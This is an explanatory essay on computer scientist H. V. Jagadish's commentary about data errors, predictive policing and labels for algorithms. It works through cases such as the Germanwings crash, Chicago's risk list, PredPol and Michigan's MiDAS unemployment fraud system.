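# H. V. Jagadish's public commentary on the risks of data and AI

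## Jagadish's career and his 2015 argument about data quality

H. V. Jagadish is a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who works on databases, which are systems for storing and searching large collections of records. Since 2015 he has also written for general readers about the harm that data-driven systems can do, for example when the records behind them are wrong or when officials treat a statistical estimate as a fact about a person. His first such article was about the quality of "big data", data sets too large for people to check entry by entry.

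According to his university homepage, Jagadish earned a doctorate from Stanford, worked for many years at AT&T, where he eventually headed the database department, spent a short time at the University of Illinois, and joined Michigan in the autumn of 1999. Much of his research is about making databases usable for people without technical training, but an older line of work is more relevant to the 2015 article. The highest-ranked of his 135 papers on Database Paper Browser's *HV Jagadish* page, from 2001, is about approximate string joins, which match pieces of text that are nearly identical. Databases need a method like this to link differently spelled names that belong to the same person.

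Jagadish directed the Michigan Institute for Data and AI in Society (MIDAS) from 2019 to 2025, according to *Trustworthy by Design*, the institute's account of its work on responsible AI. In it he argues that researchers who care about fairness still need tools, training and institutions that "make doing the right thing the default, not a heroic extra effort." He also teaches Data Science Ethics, a free online course on edX and Coursera.

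His two articles of 2015 appeared in The Conversation, a non-profit news site where academics write for the public and journalists edit their work. The Conversation's *Republishing guidelines* allow any outlet to reprint an article for free if it credits the author and links back. The outlet may adjust references to time and place and apply its house style, but any material edit needs the author's approval. The same argument can therefore appear under several headlines. The August article ran on the science site Phys.org on 5 August 2015 as *Big Data analyses depend on starting with clean data points*. The World Economic Forum reprinted it the same month as *How inaccuracies creep into big data*, with a note that publication did not imply endorsement. Jagadish's *The promise and perils of predictive policing based on big data* followed in November 2015, and Gizmodo also carried it. University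 of Michigan's *H.V. Jagadish* page includes a 2019 feature on automated decisions, "Built by humans. Ruled by computers.", among the engineering college's stories.

### Four kinds of error and how they arise

*Big Data analyses depend on starting with clean data points* (Jagadish, 2015) begins with data cleaning, which means finding and correcting errors before analysis. Jagadish counts it among the major costs of most data projects. An analyst can read every entry in a small data set but has to leave the checking of a large one to software. He names four kinds of error, which the table illustrates with records from an invented clinic with five patients.

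| Kind of error | The truth | What the clinic's file contains |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect value | Ana Ruiz lives at 25 Elm Street | Ana Ruiz, 125 Elm Street |
| Missing entry | Ben Cole was born in 1984 | Ben Cole, year of birth blank |
| Two people merged ("aliasing") | One John Smith, born 1961, takes a blood thinner; another, born 1990, is allergic to penicillin | One John Smith, born 1961, blood thinner, penicillin allergy |
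| One person split ("multiple entry") | Katherine Olsen came twice | Katherine Olsen, one visit; Catherine Olson, one visit |

Every row in the file is faulty, but a simple count would not reveal this because the merger and the split cancel out, leaving five rows for five patients. The younger John Smith's allergy is still in another man's record.

Errors get into data in several ways. The most familiar is people filling in web forms carelessly. Software can correct many of these errors by comparing entries with other information. It can check a ZIP code against a street address, or move the state to its proper field when someone types "Plainfield, NJ" as the city. If the houses on a street are numbered from 1 to 80, it can flag 125 as impossible, but it cannot determine from the street alone whether the person meant 25 or 12.

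Linking data sets is a second source of trouble. The match is straightforward if both sets use a unique identifier, such as a social security number. Without one, Jagadish warns, some entries that should be distinct are linked, and others that belong together stay apart. These errors produce the merged and split patients in the table. A stricter matching rule reduces false merges but leaves more records split. If the clinic requires identical spelling, Katherine Olsen's record will stay split in two. Accepting near matches would join the two parts but probably also merge the records of some different patients.

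Errors also arise when software reduces something complicated to categories. Jagadish's example is a restaurant review reduced to "loved", "liked" or "hated" for ambiance, food, service and value. These ratings can be counted, but assigning them requires interpreting what the reviewer meant. A diner who writes that the soup was worth the two-hour wait has commented on the service, but it is not obvious how to categorize the comment.

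### Why lies are harder to clean than mistakes

These errors are all accidental, but Jagadish's main claim is that deliberate falsehoods are "almost impossible to clean." If a person enters a neighbor's address as their own, the entry passes every check because the street and house number exist and the ZIP code matches. Cleaning software mostly tests whether an entry could be true, so it tends to miss the plausible falsehoods that a sensible liar would choose.

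Jagadish makes an exception for software that knows more about the person, which may catch the lie. Websites do this on a small scale when they email a link that the user must click to prove that the address works. He calls such verification expensive and unfriendly, and prefers that a site earn a reputation for not misusing addresses. He concludes that anyone who collects data should, at the very least, not give people a reason to cheat.

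Jagadish gives the US Census Bureau as an example of an institution that follows the rule. The bureau can promise to use people's answers only for statistics and never for collecting taxes. The answers would help find tax cheats, and Jagadish concedes that catching them might be desirable. But laws in most countries forbid this use, because people would have a motive to lie on their census forms if they knew the tax office could read them.

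In a hypothetical census of 1,000 households, 40 each have one lodger whose rent they hide from the tax office. While the census is confidential, every household lists everyone who lives there and the count is right. If the tax office gains access and all 40 households leave the lodger off the form, it learns nothing about them and the census misses 40 people. If only half of them do, the tax office catches 20 households and the census misses 20 people. The outcome depends on how many people would give false answers, which Jagadish does not estimate. He writes that people give correct data only if they feel they can trust the collection, so a legal guarantee of confidentiality would not protect the count if nobody believed it.

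He then applied the argument to the crash of 24 March 2015, when Andreas Lubitz, a co-pilot for the German airline Germanwings, flew an airliner into the French Alps and killed all 150 people on board, including himself. Some commentators held that Lufthansa, the parent company, should have had complete access to Lubitz's mental health record. Jagadish answered that a man so keen to fly would do everything possible to keep a disqualifying condition out of a record that could be used against him. The record would become less truthful, and society would have given up privacy "without any safety payoff." He proposed keeping medical records confidential and qualifying pilots through tests outside the formal medical system.

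### The pilot argument and the later evidence

When he wrote this, France's air safety investigators, the BEA, had published only a preliminary report. The BEA's *Final Report* (2016) supplied the medical history. Lubitz had a severe depressive episode in 2008 and 2009, and his medical certificate carried a waiver that would become invalid if he relapsed. In December 2014 he began to show symptoms again and consulted several doctors, including a psychiatrist, but he never contacted an aero-medical examiner, who certifies pilots as fit to fly. On 10 March 2015 a private physician diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended psychiatric hospital treatment. None of the doctors treating him informed the authorities, and some of their sick notes never reached the airline.

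The investigators listed Lubitz's "probable fear of losing his right to fly" and the lack of insurance against lost income among the factors that may have contributed. This is good evidence for Jagadish's account of motives, as Lubitz sought help from doctors whose records stayed confidential and avoided the examiners who could have grounded him. But the case also supports the opposing view, because a doctor had the relevant fact on file two weeks before the crash, and a duty to report it might have kept Lubitz out of the cockpit. Jagadish could reply that Lubitz would never have gone to the doctor under such a duty, and one case is not enough to show which view is right.

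The BEA's recommendations drew on both lines of thought. Mediapart's *Germanwings probe urges doctors inform mentally unstable pilots* reported that the BEA wanted rules requiring doctors to inform the authorities when a patient's health was very likely to affect public safety, even without the patient's consent. The BEA also wanted to set up peer support groups and, according to The Regulatory Review's *What Should Regulators Do About Pilot Depression?* (2016), to soften the consequences of losing a license through illness. In Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Germanwings crash* (2016), however, Johann Reuss of the German accident investigation agency saw no need to change the law on confidentiality and suggested checklists for doctors instead.

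The BEA's duty to report is much narrower than the complete access for employers that Jagadish criticized. Most pilots' records would stay confidential, and a pilot with mild anxiety would have less to fear from a doctor. It is hard to say how much less, because a patient cannot know beforehand what the doctor will decide to report.

Surveys suggest that the fear is widespread. William Hoffman, a neurologist and aeromedical researcher, and six other physicians questioned 3,765 US pilots. Of these, 2,111 (56.1%) said they had avoided health care at some point, mainly for fear of losing their medical certificate, according to *Embracing the Principles of Preventative Medicine* (2023), an article from the airline pilots' union, ALPA. Avoidance includes seeing a doctor outside the usual system so that no record exists, as Hoffman explained in Scientific American. About a quarter (26.8%) said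 they had misrepresented or withheld information. The conclusions are limited because the sample mixed airline pilots with military, corporate and private ones. Hoffman's team also recruited through social media advertisements and Air Force clinics, according to Practical Neurology's *Airline pilots may hide medical problems according to new research study*, and pilots with a grievance about the medical rules may have been more likely to answer.

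In another survey, 66% of civilian pilots who fly for pay reported some form of avoidance, compared with 44% of those who do not, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. People with a salary at stake hide more, as one would expect from Jagadish's argument, though the two groups surely differ in other ways too.

None of this establishes his stronger claim that opening the records would not improve safety. Suppose that every pilot with a dangerous condition now gets treatment and keeps flying. Opening the records would lead a share *h* of them to avoid doctors and fly untreated, and would ground the rest. If an untreated pilot is *k* times as dangerous as a treated one, the total danger falls only when *h* × *k* is less than 1. If *k* is 2, safety improves as long as fewer than half of these pilots avoid doctors, but if *k* is 5, safety gets worse once more than a fifth do. Jagadish's conclusion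 therefore holds only for some values of *h* and *k*, and Hoffman's survey provides neither. His 26.8% includes pilots with nothing serious to conceal, and he measured it under the existing rules.

The remedy is the weakest part of the argument. Pilots already had periodic examinations by an aero-medical examiner, separate from their ordinary medical care, and Lubitz held a valid medical certificate. A psychiatric assessment relies heavily on what the person chooses to disclose, and a pilot who would deceive his own doctor has the same reason to deceive the examiner. Carrier Management (2016) reported that the BEA's investigators asked for closer monitoring of pilots with a known history of mental illness but ruled out in-depth psychological tests for all pilots.

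US policy has since taken another route, which is to reduce the professional risk of being honest. Pilots there must already disclose mental health treatment to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to Reuters' *US Senate approves legislation to address pilot, air traffic control mental health* (2026), an expert panel that the agency convened in late 2023 found that about 20% of pilots and air traffic controllers who report a mental health issue are initially disqualified from work, and that approval to use an antidepressant can take more than a year. In September 2025, the House of Representatives passed a Mental Health in Aviation Act that would give the FAA two years to update its rules to encourage people to seek help and disclose their conditions. The Senate unanimously approved its own version in late September 2026, together with a bill that would require a clear list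 of permitted medications, according to Daleo's *U.S. Senate Passes Aviation Mental Health Legislation* (2026).

The FAA also acted on its own in August 2026, when it began to let medical examiners renew the certificates of eligible pilots with anxiety, depression and related conditions, as Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Gives AMEs More Authority on Mental Health Medical Renewals*. These measures address the problem Jagadish identified without adopting his remedy. The FAA still uses medical records to decide who can fly, but an honest entry should do less harm to a pilot's career. In a column of 3 November 2026, *Pilots Hide Things From Their AME and Congress Just Admitted Why*, Darragh (2026) attributed the concealment to decades in which pilots learned that honesty could end a career. The measures may therefore take time to work, because these pilots will want to see colleagues disclose an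 illness and keep flying before they do the same.

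## The 2015 article on predictive policing

Jagadish's November 2015 article is about predictive policing, which means using past data to estimate where crime will happen or who will commit it. Memphis, Minneapolis and Miami were already trying some form of it, and Time magazine had listed it among the best inventions of 2011. Jagadish had warned about faulty records that August, but this article is mostly about what can go wrong when the records are correct.

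Jagadish builds the argument in four steps. First, predictions can be only as good as the input data, which often contain errors. Second, even perfect data, processed without bias, reveal only correlations, for example between buying a gun and later violence. Third, correlations yield only probabilities. An algorithm given data on someone's troubled childhood, gang friends, unemployment and new gun could show only that this person was likely to commit a violent crime, and to treat the forecast as guaranteed would be "to deny free will." Finally, when officials act on a probability, some of the people they act against will be innocent. The argument does not depend on the remark about free will, because nobody can predict with certainty which house will have a burst pipe either, and that involves no human choice.

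### Adding up burglaries and singling out people

Jagadish does not object to using probabilities in aggregate. Analysts can estimate the chance that a particular house will be burgled on a given day from records of similar houses on similar days. An insurer can add up a house's daily chances over a year to set a premium, and a police department can add up the chances across a neighborhood to decide where to send patrols.

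Suppose a neighborhood has 2,000 houses, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of being burgled on any day. The police can expect about 60 burglaries a month, and if the burglaries are independent, the total will usually fall between 45 and 75. That estimate is precise enough for planning patrols, but the police can tell very little from it about any one house, which has a 97% chance of not being burgled that month.

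This arithmetic applies to people as well as places, because 1,000 people with a known average risk also yield a fairly dependable total. The difference is in what the police do next. A patrol spreads its burden over everyone on the street and may deter a burglar without accusing any resident, while a warning or an arrest falls on one person. Jagadish grants that customs agents and tax authorities also have to target likely culprits, since they cannot search every bag or audit every return. An innocent traveler loses some time, but he writes that predictive policing "can do real harm."

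He also doesn't mention that adding up the estimates for single houses tends to cancel only random errors. If the records overstate crime throughout a neighborhood, the errors accumulate.

### The murder calculation

Jagadish illustrates the harm with invented figures. A typical citizen has a one-in-a-million chance of committing a murder, and a flagged man named Tyrone has a one-in-a-thousand chance. Because Tyrone is a thousand times as likely to kill, it makes statistical sense for the police to concentrate on him. But of 1,000 men like him, one is a murderer and the other 999 are false positives, innocent people flagged wrongly. There are so many false positives because murder is so rare in the whole population (it has a very low base rate) that even a thousand times the typical risk is small. Jagadish asks how much harm to the 999 we would accept to stop the one, but does not answer.

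The one murderer is an average. With these figures, there is a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 men will kill anyone.

If his figures are applied to a city of a million people, 1,000 of them flagged, the flagged group should commit one murder (1,000 × 1/1,000) and the other 999,000 people about one (999,000 × 1/1,000,000). The list is informative, since 0.1% of the population accounts for about half of the expected murders, but a program that worked perfectly on everyone flagged would still leave the other half. If it prevented only a quarter of the flagged group's expected murders, the police would have to intervene with 4,000 people to prevent one. That might be a good tradeoff if the intervention were job training and a terrible one if it were constant surveillance.

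### Tyrone Brown and the driver with a patrol car behind him

The name in the example belongs to a real person. *Police Program Aims to Pinpoint Those Most Likely to Commit Crimes*, a New York Times story by Eligon and Williams (2015), described how Tyrone Brown, 29, attended a meeting in Kansas City at his probation officer's request. About 30 other men with criminal records were there. A police captain showed slides of people the police were cracking down on, including a mug shot of Brown that linked him to a group implicated in a homicide. Brown denied any part in a killing. Officials told the men that after the next violent act by anyone in their group, the police would pursue every member for any offense they could prove.

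In Jagadish's account, the algorithm picked Brown out because of "the company he kept." But the Times reported that Brown also had a record of drug and assault charges, and that the police regarded him as the head of a group and thought a change of heart on his part might influence the others. The Times also reported that the program helped him find housing and pushed him to get a job, and that he came to see some benefit in it.

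There may have been no algorithm either. A month before Jagadish's article, David Kennedy, a criminologist working with Kansas City on the program, disputed the Times story in *Police Can't Predict the Future. Fortunately, They Don't Have to* (2015). He wrote that the city identified group members by observing who spent time and committed crimes together. Kennedy had an interest in defending the program, but the Times also reported that patrol officers met about once a quarter to pool what they had heard on the street. So Jagadish's description of the case is probably wrong. His point about base rates still holds, because it applies to a list made by hand as much as to one made by a computer, and Kennedy himself wrote that most group members "will never kill anybody."

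The program's effect on violence is unclear. Kansas City had about 80 murders in 2014, down from more than 100 a year, but Flatland's *Jump in Murders Prompts Changes in Kansas City Anti-Violence Program* reported 106 in 2015 with a few days of the year left.

Jagadish's last example is a driver with points on his license whom a patrol car follows on every trip. Most people occasionally roll through a stop sign without getting a ticket. This driver gets one every time, so his record gets worse even if he is doing his best. If two drivers each roll through 50 stop signs a year, and the police normally notice one such offense in 50, the ordinary driver gets one ticket and the driver being followed gets 50. Anyone who later checks their records will conclude that the police were following the right man.

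### Chicago's list

Chicago is a better test of the argument than Kansas City because its police did use a statistical model. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the first version of the city's list, which named 426 people in March 2013. The model counted how often someone had been arrested with a person who later became a homicide victim, or with a co-arrestee of such a person. It estimated the risk of being murdered, not of committing murder, but the police treated everyone on the list as a "person of interest."

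Over the next year, three of the 426 people on the list became homicide victims. This rate of 0.7% was 233 times that of the average Chicago resident, but more than 99% of the people on the list were not murdered, which resembles Jagadish's example. However, the city had 405 homicides that year, so the list contained fewer than 1% of the victims, whereas his figures imply half for a city of a million.

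Saunders and colleagues then compared the people on the list with others who had similar scores and histories but were not on it. Those on the list were no less likely to be shot or murdered, but they were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, perhaps because officers looking for suspects consulted the list. This looks like a more serious form of the driver's problem, though the finding rests on only nine arrested people, and some of the arrests may have solved real crimes. The evaluation is weaker evidence on whether such a program could work, because commanders received almost no guidance on what to do with the names, and most just told officers to contact the people listed.

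One man on the list was Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no violent record. In 2013, a police commander came to his home to warn him against committing further crimes (Lum and Isaac, *To predict and serve?*, 2016). His case fits Jagadish's argument more closely than Brown's.

The number of false positives depends heavily on which outcome the model predicts. According to the developers of Chicago's model, 29% of the 400 people who scored highest on a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months, as victims or offenders. At that rate, a list of 1,000 people would contain 710 false positives and 290 correct predictions, compared with 999 and one in the murder example.

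### Whether the patrols reduced crime

Jagadish covers the benefits in one sentence, writing that statistics on reduced crime "support our intuitive expectations." He links to a University of California report on a trial in Los Angeles. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes the trial in detail. Each of 510 test days in three police divisions was randomly assigned a map made by either an algorithm or a crime analyst. Both maps marked 150-by-150-meter boxes where officers were to spend their spare time. The officers did not know which kind of map they had.

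The algorithm came from the study of earthquakes. It estimates the rate of crime in a box at time *t* as

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *t*ᵢ))

where μ is the long-term rate in that box and the sum runs over earlier crimes there, at times *t*ᵢ. Each crime raises the rate for a while, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. The parameter θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω determines how quickly the effect fades.

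In one division, the algorithm's boxes contained 4.7% of crimes and the analyst's contained 2.1%, each measured on days when officers did not have that map. Boxes placed at random would have contained 1%. The algorithm's forecasts were clearly better, although most crimes still happened outside its boxes.

The evidence that it reduced crime is weaker. The researchers' figure of 7.4% comes from relating each day's crimes to the minutes that officers spent in the boxes. On algorithm days, 1,000 more minutes were associated with about one fewer crime. On analyst days, the estimated effect was less than half as large and not statistically significant. But the researchers randomized only the maps, not the minutes. Officers probably have more spare time on quiet days, which would produce the same pattern even if the patrols deterred no crime.

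Comparing the days directly avoids this problem and shows hardly any difference. The Foothill division had 346 burglaries and vehicle crimes on 62 algorithm days and 347 on 62 analyst days. In North Hollywood the daily averages were 8.7 and 8.9. A trial of this size could miss a modest benefit, so the result does not prove that the software was useless. Two of the seven researchers had founded PredPol, the company that sold the algorithm, and three others sat on its board of advisors.

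CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of program evaluations, rates the Los Angeles program "Promising." It presents the 7.4% as a reduction compared with the analysts' patrols, but the trial did not establish such a reduction. The same database rates hot spots policing, the general practice of concentrating officers where crime is common, as effective against crime overall. Saunders and colleagues summarize an experiment in Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no drop in property crime when forecasts replaced conventional hot spot maps. Jagadish's intuition about patrols has decent support, but it is uncertain how much the prediction software adds.

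Gizmodo's *Crime prediction software promised to be free of biases* later examined PredPol's predictions for 38 US law enforcement agencies from 2018 to 2021. Only one agency supplied more than a few days of data on when officers were in the predicted boxes, and those data were sparse. Without such data, nobody outside a department can tell whether a box had little crime because the forecast was wrong or because the patrol prevented it.

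### Feedback in Oakland's drug records

The driver's problem can also affect whole neighborhoods, and so the kind of place-based forecast that Jagadish accepts. Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested this with drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics, then compared the result with police records from 2010. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest.

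They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have sent officers to Black residents' neighborhoods so often that Black people would have faced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white people, although both groups used drugs at roughly the same rate. In a further simulation, they assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and they added the extra crimes to the data. The algorithm then predicted with steadily increasing confidence that crime was concentrated in the places it had already chosen.

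PredPol objected that its product did not forecast drug crime. A company representative told Mic, in *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it left drug offenses out because police can enforce drug laws selectively. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that the argument applies to any crime records that depend on police attention or on residents' willingness to report. Even data that were representative at first would become skewed once patrols followed the forecasts.

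Her reply is right in principle, but the 20% is an assumption, not a measurement, and the size of the effect must vary by offense. Most burglaries enter the records because a victim calls the police, whether or not a patrol is nearby, while officers find much drug possession by searching people. Burglary is therefore easier to defend as Jagadish's example of harmless forecasting than drug crime would have been.

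### Racial bias

Jagadish anticipated several objections. He acknowledged faulty data, described how surveillance can create its own justification, and wrote that tactics raise civil liberty concerns "even if effective in reducing crime." He did not discuss race, which appears only in the title of an article he links to.

Racial profiling was part of the public debate about predictive policing at the time. In the Times story that Jagadish cited, Ezekiel Edwards of the American Civil Liberties Union warned that predictive policing tended to legitimize the profiling of racial minorities in poor neighborhoods. Two days after Jagadish's article, the Brennan Center's *Can Predictive Policing Be Ethical and Effective?* (2015) focused mainly on racial profiling.

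Jagadish assumes perfect data and unbiased processing, which strengthens his argument by showing that innocent people suffer even then. But the assumption also hides how unevenly the harm may fall. A Scientific American essay excerpted in Crimbrary's *How to Fight Bias with Predictive Policing* (2018) explains that crime-prediction models can flag Black and white defendants with equal precision and still falsely flag Black defendants more often. A hypothetical example with two groups of 1,000 people shows why.

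| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| People flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged people who will reoffend | 300 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| Flagged people who will not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| Share of all non-reoffenders who are flagged | 200 of 500 (40%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |

In both groups, 60% of the people flagged go on to reoffend, but people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in the other group. This gap comes from the different base rates, so cleaner data would not remove it. In practice, the base rates are uncertain because models learn from arrests and convictions, and the Oakland study shows how much arrests can differ from behavior.

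### Predictive policing in 2025 and 2026

Some early American adopters had given up the technology by then. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in the spring of 2020, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*. Santa Cruz, which Time had singled out in 2011, became the first city in the US to ban predictive policing that June, and Oakland followed in January 2021. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica, and CrimeSolutions lists the Los Angeles program as no longer active.

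The practice continues in other forms. In September 2026 Techdirt relayed, on its *predictive policing* page, an investigation by the news site 404 Media into Border Patrol units that analyze Americans' financial activity and other data. The units pass their results to local police, who stop drivers whom nobody suspects of a specific crime. These drivers are in much the same position as the drivers Jagadish described, except that they may have no bad record.

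The use of such systems is growing in Europe. *New technology, old injustice*, a 2025 comparative report by the civil liberties group Statewatch, found that police forces were developing systems to forecast where crime will occur, mostly from historical data. Statewatch and its partners want a ban, according to eucrim's *Comparative Report Calls for Ban on "Predictive Policing" Systems*. In Britain, the Green MP Siân Berry tabled an amendment in June 2025 to prohibit predictive policing, Computer Weekly reported.

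The British government has instead promoted police AI. By January 2026 police chiefs were evaluating around 100 AI projects, with predictive analytics among the main uses, Biometric Update's *UK Home Office explores policing with AI* reported. A new government body, Police.AI, is to examine such tools and help the 43 forces of England and Wales introduce them. *Police use of AI* (Cardoso, 2026) cited a map of more than 70 AI tools already in use there. The researchers behind the map called for independent national evaluation and mandatory transparency, according to Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing*, and Police.AI promised a public register for the autumn. But in August, Statewatch's *England and Wales growing gap between power and regulation of police AI* reported that a government factsheet suggested forces would not have to complete the register and could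 withhold information to protect investigations or commercial interests.

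## Automated decisions and labels for algorithms, from 2019

In the University of Michigan's 2019 magazine feature *Built by humans. Ruled by computers*, Jagadish proposes "nutritional labels" for algorithms, which are short standard summaries of what an algorithm uses and how it behaves, for people who did not build it. The feature opens with the case of Brian Russell, an electrician who had drawn unemployment benefits between jobs. In 2014, a Michigan state computer system found that he had committed fraud. It put the overpayment at $4,300, and a 400% penalty plus interest raised his debt to about $22,000. Russell learned of the finding only when his 2015 tax refund disappeared.

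The state's software was called MiDAS but is unrelated to MIDAS, the Michigan data institute that Jagadish directed. According to the feature, the software accused about 50,000 people in nearly two years, and a state review found that more than 90% of the accusations were false.

### How a mismatch became a fraud finding

The Michigan unemployment fraud system went into use in October 2013. The agency also laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators, as Gilman (2026) recounts in *Code and Consequences*. The software compared the weekly income claimants reported with the quarterly totals their employers reported. It "spread" each quarterly total over every week, in the words of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, even if the claimant had truthfully reported no income in some of them.

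For example, a roofer might earn $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, lose the job, and claim benefits for the other eight. The software assigns $500 to each of the 13 weeks, so the roofer seems to have hidden $4,000 of earnings. Every record is true and belongs to the right person, so neither data cleaning nor the better record linkage that Jagadish discussed in 2015 would have helped.

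Jagadish and his Michigan colleague Danai Koutra were working on a similar problem with maps. Their system, GeoAlign, was being developed to compare figures that agencies collect for different areas, such as crime by county and home ownership by ZIP code. Dividing a county's crime among its ZIP codes by land area assumes that crime is spread evenly, just as the state's software assumed that wages were. GeoAlign instead estimates where crime occurred by using something that correlates with it and has a known address, such as tax-delinquent properties. Such an estimate may be good enough for research, but a state needs the actual weekly payroll to accuse someone of fraud.

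After finding a mismatch, the software posted a multiple-choice questionnaire to the claimant's online account. Certain answers led automatically to a finding of fraud, and so did failing to reply within ten days. Many accounts were dormant because the software searched back six years. The claimants who later sued said the agency sent no email or letter telling people to check their accounts. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, but nobody at the agency examined intent in these cases.

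The feature's figure of more than 90% is too high for the accusations as a whole. It matches a finding of 93%, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported covered only some of the cases. According to the full results in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the state reversed 85% of 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of 22,589 that an investigator had also handled, or about 70% overall. The state said that in most of the reversed cases people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. It had an interest in describing its errors that way. If the description is right, the software often detected a real overpayment but wrongly treated an honest mistake as fraud.

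The 44% is a reason for caution about human review, because an investigator who relies on the same averaged wages as the computer is likely to repeat its mistake. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72% of the reversals in a partial count of staff-handled cases to averaged wages.

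### Court rulings and settlements

The agency stopped issuing fraud findings made by computer alone in August 2015, and in 2017 the legislature required human involvement. The state also refunded $20.8 million and dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

Compensation for the wider damage took longer. The agency had told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910, and it took his tax refund even though he had protested on time. Three months later, it admitted that he had done nothing wrong and returned the money. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices held that people could sue the state for money damages if it took their property without due process, meaning fair notice and a chance to be heard. Two of the three dissenters thought only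 the legislature could create such a remedy.

A judge approved a $20 million settlement of the case on 29 January 2024 (MIRS, *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*, 2024). The settlement covered about 3,000 people (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024) of the roughly 40,000 whom the system had wrongly accused. The gap may be partly due to an earlier ruling in the case that required claimants to act within six months of first losing property. A separate $55 million settlement, for people who had to repay benefits before their appeals were over, was awaiting approval in April 2025.

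Officials and contractors paid much less. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let a due process claim go ahead in 2019. But in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), it granted immunity to the last two agency supervisors in the case, because the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took anything from them. According to Gilman, two contractors settled for $120,000 and $60,000.

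### The five parts of the label

Jagadish compares his remedy to the nutrition panel on a cereal box. A shopper wants to know what is in the cereal but does not need to know how the factory made it. *A Nutritional Label for Rankings* (Yang, Stoyanovich and colleagues, 2018), which Jagadish co-wrote, sets out the design. The paper's program, Ranking Facts, produces a label for any ranked list, such as university departments or loan applicants.

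The table shows how an invented committee ranks five applicants for two scholarships. The committee weights the interview at 60% and the test at 40%.

| Applicant | School | Interview | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Private | 80 | 90 | 84.0 |
| Bo | Private | 79 | 88 | 82.6 |
| Cem | Public | 81 | 84 | 82.2 |
| Dee | Public | 80 | 70 | 76.0 |
| Eli | Public | 81 | 55 | 70.6 |

The *recipe* lists the factors and their intended weights, here 60% and 40%. The *ingredients* are the factors most closely associated with a high rank, which can be quite different. The interviewers gave everyone nearly the same mark, so interviews account for at most 1.2 points of difference between applicants, while tests account for up to 14. The final order is the same as the order of the test scores. Yang and colleagues found the same thing in a ranking of computer science departments. Students'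 scores on the GRE, a graduate admissions test, had a weight in the formula but hardly affected the result, because the top ten departments had much the same scores as the rest.

Ingredients can also include factors that are not in the formula. Slides from the research project Data, Responsibly (2016) show departments ranked by average publication count, where the score correlated with faculty size.

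*Stability* describes whether a slight change in the data would reorder the list. If Cem's interviewer had given him 82 instead of 81, his score would be 82.8 and he would take the second scholarship from Bo. Changing the weights to 70% and 30% would have the same effect. Ranking Facts fits a line through the scores and treats a shallow slope as a sign of instability. This method can miss a small gap at the cutoff. In the table, scores fall by a comfortable 3.3 points per rank on average, but only 0.4 points separate the last winner from the first loser.

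*Fairness* compares a group's share of the winners with its share of the applicants. Both winners went to private schools, although three of the five applicants went to public ones. The program uses statistical tests, however. A random draw would pick the two private-school applicants one time in ten, so this result would not count as unfair at the usual 5% threshold. *Diversity* shows that 100% of the winners and 40% of the applicants went to private schools, but does not rate the result as fair or unfair.

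### Whether a label would have helped in Michigan

Jagadish argued that governments often have to take a software provider's word for how a system works, and that a label would tell officials "what they're signing off on." That doesn't quite fit the Michigan case, where, according to the Sixth Circuit, agency staff drafted the questionnaires and the agency wanted to automate as many decisions as it could. The agency hardly needed a label to learn that the system treated unanswered questionnaires as fraud. A label would have helped claimants, their lawyers and journalists more, since a published recipe that mentioned averaged wages might have exposed the error within weeks.

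The design's five parts also omit the most important number, the share of findings that are wrong. A system that falsely accused men and women at the same rate would pass the fairness test. The omission is surprising because Jagadish's 2015 article on policing was largely about false positives. Leaving out an error rate makes sense for university rankings, where nobody knows the true order, but a finding that a claimant committed fraud is either right or wrong.

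An error rate would be useful only if someone other than the seller checked it. MIDAS gives the example of software that hundreds of hospitals used to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its maker, Epic Systems, reported accuracy of 76% to 83%. When researchers at Michigan's own hospital system tested it on nearly 40,000 hospitalizations in 2021, it missed 67% of sepsis cases, though it issued alerts for almost one patient in five. Yang and colleagues wanted vendors to produce the labels because outside testing puts the burden on users. They have a fair point about who should pay for testing, but if Epic had written its own label, doctors would presumably have read Epic's more favorable figures.

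### Sabre and the limits of disclosure

The 2019 feature raises its own objection that labels work only if the engineers and managers who read them choose to act well. Its example is Sabre, the flight booking system that American Airlines introduced in 1960 and later offered to travel agents. By the 1980s, agents had noticed that the first search result was often an American Airlines flight that was longer and more expensive than those below it. When Congress questioned the airline's chief executive, Robert Crandall, he readily admitted the bias and asked why he would build such a system if he couldn't rig it. According to the feature, Congress then ordered the company to make the code public.

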